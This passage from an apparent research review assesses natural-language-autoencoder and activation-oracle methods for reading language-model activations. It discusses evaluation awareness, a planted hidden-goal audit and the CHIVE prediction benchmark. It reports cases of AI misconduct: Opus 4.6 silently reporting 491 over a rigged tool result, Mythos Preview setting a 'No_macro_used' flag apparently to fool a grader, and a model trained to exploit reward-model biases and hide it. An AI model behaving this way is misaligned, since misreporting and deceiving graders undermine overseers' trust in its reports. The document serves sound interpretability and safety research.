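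The vector may also have produced odd answers by blurring the information about the reward rather than reversing it, since Opus gives odd numbers whenever it has no reason to do otherwise. In both cases the description would be right that the activation contains information about the reward and that Opus uses it, but only a reversal would show that Opus had come to treat even numbers as penalised. Asking Opus for any number at all could distinguish the two cases. A belief in a penalty should push the answers towards odd numbers, while blurred information should return them to the mix Opus gives without the code.

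The result is also hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Opus's choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt and on how the computer carries out the arithmetic. The size of the reward strongly affects the rate of even answers, but the published prompt sets it at 0.2 while the appendix describes it as 1. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, which they attribute to differences in sampling parameters. So the experiment is some evidence about one model under one set of conditions, and outside researchers can't easily check it.

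Comparing prompts with and without the line of code had already shown that Opus uses the reward. The intervention adds evidence about where some of the information about the reward is. It also adds evidence that the NLA's words for the reward correspond to a direction that Opus responds to roughly as expected.

### Sufficient and necessary

Both edits add something to the activation. If the output changes, the added direction is *sufficient* to change it under those conditions. This does not show that the information already there was *necessary*, which would require showing that the output changes when that information is removed. For example, suppose Opus makes no plan at the line break and picks a rhyme for "grab it" only when it reaches the end of the second line. A strong enough "mouse" vector could still make it write "mouse", although there was no earlier plan for the vector to replace.

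Ma and Rui also tried steering, using the average difference between activations for two rhymes, multiplied by 1.5. At the line break, this worked in Gemma-3-27B but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which agrees with their replacement experiments. At moderate strength, a vector that carries the right information may have no effect if it is at a position the model doesn't use for that information, so sufficiency in this sense is not guaranteed. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly reports that steering can change many models' rhymes and answers to questions. But the strength matters, and because the NLA procedure discards the length of $\Delta$, $\alpha$ alone doesn't show how far the edit exceeds a normal difference between "rabbit" and "mouse".

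*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows how to run the two tests separately. It studies a direction $d$, of length 1, that distinguishes activations for different languages. To steer, it adds up to 30 times the average difference between two languages along $d$. To remove the information, it uses

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. This sets the activation's coordinate along $d$ to the average value and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ alone. If the average coordinate is 2 and this activation's is 5, removal returns it to 2. Steering could raise it to 20, a value that the model might never produce by itself. The paper includes matched random vectors as controls.

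For the couplet, a researcher could delete every reference to the rhyme from the NLA's description and use the difference between the original and edited reconstructions as $d$. Removing that direction at the line break, without adding "mouse" or any other replacement, would test whether Opus needs the information there to write "rabbit". If the probability of "rabbit" fell clearly, and by more than it does after removing a direction from an unrelated edit, that would be good evidence that the description reports something Opus uses. If the probability did not fall, that would mean Opus can write "rabbit" without the information, perhaps because it can choose the rhyme again from "grab it".

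Replacing an activation with one from another prompt, as Ma and Rui did, removes the original information and inserts an activation that the model really does produce. Even so, they caution that the inserted rhyme might affect the output only because they put it there artificially, and they propose further experiments on the parts of Gemma that carry it. In two controls, they replaced the activation at the last word with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather, and the model almost never switched to the "fear" rhyme. This shows that the switch requires the right information. If they had also counted how often the original rhyme survived, these controls would have shown whether the model needed the original activation to produce that rhyme.

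### The tool that returned 492

An experiment can also support a description without using its wording. While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output but told it to report results accurately.

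According to the NLA's descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and it went back to that answer when it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature inside a model contributed to a particular output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into a large set of recurring components. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" active while Opus was reading the problem, before the tool had returned anything. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on its earlier result.

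The attribution graph complements the steering experiments because it adds nothing to the activations, so it estimates the contribution of information that was already there. It also doesn't depend on the verbalizer or the reconstructor. If the verbalizer recovered the problem, the tool's output and the reply, its claim that Opus had done the sum in advance could have been a guess, but a guess would not explain why "ends with 91" features are active on the original problem.

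The graph is still an estimate based on gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to very small changes in each feature. A large change can have a different effect, so a stronger test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and check whether Opus then reports 492. If the description is correct, Opus should also be more likely to accept the tool's result when the sum is too hard to do in advance.

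This evidence supports only part of what the NLA reported. At the token where Opus misreported the tool's result, the descriptions also referred to deception and to knowing that something was incorrect. Because these references did not appear at earlier tokens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as Opus noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. They may be right, but the graph traces only where the number 491 came from, so it would look the same if the NLA had confabulated the references to deception.

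## Descriptions of what the model does not say

People who test models for safety often care most about claims like the references to deception in the tool-call case, which nobody could check. A reader can use a transcript to check whether a passage mentions a Korean chronicle, but not whether a model suspects a test or is hiding a goal, because the model may never write about either.

In one of Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros but used one anyway. It also set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Its output did not explain the variable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions presented it as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. That is plausible, but a verbalizer that recovered the script could have inferred this from the script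 alone, without finding any such plan in the activations.

Most of the evidence on unspoken claims concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. The usual measure is how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, but this rate can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked after the fact, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions was 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

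### Fifty tokens per transcript

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

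To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They generated a description at each token and had a language model grade whether it showed evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's grades matched theirs on 97%.

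They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding. It was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

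Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, which is why they use 5% as the threshold. It is very rough, because a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14% could plausibly produce two flags in 50 transcripts. The rule that one description is enough also magnifies small error rates. If a share $f$ of descriptions are flagged by mistake, independently of one another, the share of transcripts flagged is

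$$1 - (1-f)^{50}.$$

This is about 5% when $f$ is 0.1%, and 26% when $f$ is 0.6%. A hand check of 186 descriptions can't distinguish a 0.1% error rate from a 0.6% one. The low rates on real traffic show that mistakes are rare there, but mistakes could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The researchers included traffic flagged for harmful content because it resembles the alignment tests, which makes it a better control for those tests than ordinary conversations. The capability benchmarks have no equally close match.

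It's also unclear how many of the flagged descriptions report a suspicion of being tested. The researchers found it difficult to write a grader that could separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format, and some of their published examples are borderline. One description that counted as aware called a text consistent with the "swebench task format", and another referred to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A model could recognise a benchmark's format without suspecting that it is being tested. The phrase about a constructed scenario is much closer to a suspicion, and the two Claude Code transcripts are further from one, since evaluations were the topic.

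### Making a test more or less obvious

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly. For example, they compared evaluations with real traffic.

They also steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, and added or subtracted this difference at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. On all six, adding the difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where the model never mentioned a test.

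For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted help. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

This is a reasonable way to test an instrument when the true values are unknown. Heating and cooling an unmarked thermometer shows that the column rises with temperature, but not what temperature each height stands for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that their measure tracks the model's suspicion but is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

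The results that support the claim about tracking also have other explanations. Rewriting a prompt removes exam-like wording as well as grounds for suspicion, so a verbalizer that reported only the style of the text would produce the same drop. Steering is less open to this objection because the prompt stays the same. But the added vector came from a prompt about testing, and the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the verbalizer received activations that still contained the vector, the result is evidence that it can recover a concept the researchers added, but not that Opus had the suspicion without steering.

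A useful control would be an ordinary copy of Opus that reads the text up to each sampled token and writes the same kind of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a similar check, asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript could lie or make inferences it hadn't made at the time. They speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation has less scope for new inferences. That is probably true, but the verbalizer is still a language model, and recovering an exam-like phrase could be enough for it to write "evaluation".

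None of the three manipulations tests whether a suspicion described by the NLA affected what Opus did. In the blackmail transcript, Opus might have suspected a test but refused to blackmail Kyle for other reasons. One could test this by editing the suspicion out of the description, steering the model as in the couplet experiment, and checking whether it becomes more willing to blackmail. Evidence from other models is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing evaluation-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on answers.

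The blackmail evaluation also produced the clearest failure of the measure. It was the only evaluation on which Opus mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these mentions. Sampling explains part of the gap, because a response can run to thousands of tokens and the remark about a test takes up only a few of them. But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to such remarks, and the descriptions there didn't express awareness either. A low NLA rate is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test on evaluations where it never mentions one.

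### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth with a *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. Their model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but does not discuss the evaluation in its reasoning.

They built the organism in two stages. First they fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The model learned the rule, but it also reasoned at length about whether to apply it. They then had another model edit that discussion out of the reasoning, and trained the organism to prefer the edited versions. At test time, they tell it in a system prompt that it is an X100 model.

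Whether the organism adds § depends strongly on what the prompt states about its situation, so it has learned more than to attach the sign to exam questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, § appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that this was an evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in 0.1% when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation.

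But the sign reflects only one kind of recognition. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original Qwen model remarked that a question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where that model inferred that the user was trying to test it ($-0.09$). That inference is closer to the suspicion in the blackmail scenario. The training may partly explain the difference, because Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark examples with the sign and real conversations without it. The organism still remarked on test-like questions in 17% of the MMLU transcripts that a judge examined, down from 34.5% for the original model.

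They then gave the organism's activations to an activation oracle built on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what § means, and asked it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They scored the oracle by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen transcript with the sign above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

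The table shows results for the oracle's best setting, which uses activations taken just before the organism starts to reason. The middle column gives scores for the same model with the oracle's training switched off. The last column, calculated from the middle one, gives the scores that model would get with its rankings reversed.

| Prompts | Oracle | Untrained model | Untrained model, reversed |
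|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with added test cues) | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 | 0.638 |

A median of 0.632 is too low for an auditor to tell which conversations the organism took for tests. It is also probably an overestimate, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 18 settings using these same four sets. The untrained model reached 0.580 when they chose its setting the same way, so they conclude that the oracle's training added little. The reversed scores also suggest this, since in this setting the untrained model separated the two groups about as well as the oracle did, but in the wrong direction. Getting the direction right is useful because an auditor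 without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores, but it doesn't mean the oracle extracted more information.

Other methods did slightly better on the same activations. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into words by estimating its average effect on the model's later output, reached 0.717. Neither was reliable across all four sets. The organism may not have classified its situation as a test or not before it began to reason, which would have left little for any method to find. However, the oracle did no better with activations from later in the transcript.

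These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Donnelly and colleagues tested oracles rather than NLAs, used a different model, and set a harder task. The oracle had to distinguish prompts *within* one set, whereas Anthropic compared whole sets of transcripts, such as benchmark problems and Claude.ai conversations, which differ in many ways. A measure can be higher on benchmarks than on real traffic without showing which benchmark problems the model recognised.

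### An audit with the answer planted in advance

Hidden goals raise the same difficulty, and researchers have again planted one so that they can grade the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier Anthropic study. Its training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

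An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated this model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. A report that only listed odd habits did not count. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied whether it could also use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA also raised the win rate for agents that could search all the training data, while the sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The agents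 tended to assume that a hidden goal came from the later training, so removing that data led them to search the part that contained the documents.

The improvement is real, but at least 85% of the audits without training data still failed. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found. Instead, it helped them connect a habit to its cause. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

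That sentence could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that did not include the invented documents. But like other NLAs, it started as a copy of its source model, which had already been trained on them. The verbalizer's weights therefore contained information about the Oxford paper before it received any activation. It could have decoded "chocolate in an omelette recipe" from the activation and added "known reward-model bias" from its weights, much as the verbalizers tested on PersonaQA produced countries that suited people's names.

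This hardly matters for winning the game. The verbalizer's weights came from the audited model, so the audited model also knew whatever the verbalizer knew about the biases before NLA training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which fits either explanation. The difference between the explanations does matter for the stronger claim that the model was *thinking of* reward models as it wrote the recipe. The win rate doesn't establish that claim, which an auditor would need in order to know why the model added chocolate.

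There is some evidence that the activations contributed. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the reward-model idea behind them, and earlier work with sparse autoencoders also found features for that idea only at earlier layers. A verbalizer relying only on its own weights should have been able to supply the idea at either layer. However, the NLAs for the two layers came from separate training runs, and how often the descriptions mention reward models can vary a lot even within one run. The researchers saw an unexplained spike in these mentions about halfway through training.

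A direct test would be to run an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same recipe and give its activations to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still called the chocolate a known reward-model bias, the phrase came from the verbalizer. This test looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

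The grading also made it easier for descriptions to count as evidence. The researchers found that the rubric from an earlier study gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause for it and adjusted the grader until it matched their own verdicts on 22 reports. An agent could then win by quoting descriptions in which the model appeared to label its own behaviour. This is fair in a game whose organisers know the answer, but the same report would still need checking in a real audit.

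### English questions, Russian answers

Descriptions sometimes suggest hypotheses that researchers can test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and described the user as someone whose first language was Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

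The same pattern appeared in five transcripts, each with a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to give so much weight to the user's supposed native language that the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

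The description was useful because it led people to look for something that turned out to exist, but that doesn't make it a faithful reading of the activations. The faulty data fits two accounts equally well. Training on it could have taught the model to form a belief about the user's native language and act on it, or to associate certain English phrasings directly with Russian output, with no belief about the user. The activations would contain "Russian" in both cases, and in the second, the verbalizer might have added the story about the user because it is a natural explanation.

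It's also uncertain how much the researchers needed the lead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best hypotheses. Opus 4.1 put malformed training data first in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 put it first in 3 of 10 and among its top three in 6. The causes were about as easy to guess in three other NLA case studies, including the tool-call case and one in which Opus kept repeating a wrong answer it had apparently memorised.

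This weakens the argument that NLAs are valuable because they suggest ideas nobody would otherwise have had. But a list of five guesses doesn't show which to pursue first, and whoever wrote the descriptions of the behaviour already knew the answer. The early references to Russian, which no question had prompted, gave the researchers a reason to take one hypothesis seriously.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

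Descriptions that help people understand why a model did something should also help them predict what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. The main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues tests this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), using behaviour that nobody planted in the model.

The researchers start with prompts taken mostly from real conversations and sample 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 then looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. An agent investigates the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways, and measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had misleading names, "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error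 occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying. After filtering out vague causes and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

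A second model then reads the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It can't edit the prompt or steer Gemma, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
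|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. Changing the number of calls or the number of tokens per call made no difference, nor did having another Claude model search overnight for better prompts. The tools also didn't help when the source model was Qwen3-8B.

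The predictors did read the tools' output, and it sometimes improved their answers. Gemma had explained an oddity in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and Opus 4.8 at first thought that this explanation depended on the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation but didn't mention decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, and Opus correctly changed its mind. In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, copying a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. Opus had leaned towards the right answer, but xqc is also a famous streamer, and Opus switched to the wrong answer after reading NLA descriptions about famous streamers.

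Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 3 (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every token raised this to 1.2%. Looser hints of a connection appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But when Karvonen and colleagues added the hints to the prediction from the transcript, the AUC rose by only 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

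This is the most direct evidence so far on whether descriptions help identify what a model uses, and it is discouraging. However, it comes from open models, and Anthropic's NLA for Gemma-3-27B is one of the NLAs for which Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support about three quarters of the assertions. A better NLA might produce better results. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that a single activation may not contain causal relationships at all, in which case finding them would require looking at the model's weights or how its parts interact.

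The selection of cases may also favour reading the transcript. Every true claim in CHIVE has a cause that someone can find by editing the prompt, so a capable reader of the prompt has a good chance of spotting it. The same kinds of tools have helped with secret words and planted goals, which don't appear in the prompt. An unspoken suspicion is an intermediate case, because its causes are in the prompt but the suspicion itself is not. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for such cases, but acknowledge that it is only a proxy.

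They also note that one could apply CHIVE's screening step to evaluation awareness. An agent could then edit prompts to make them look more or less like tests and record which edits changed the model's behaviour. If NLA-measured awareness identified the transcripts where behaviour changed better than the text alone did, that would be evidence that the descriptions report suspicions the model acts on.
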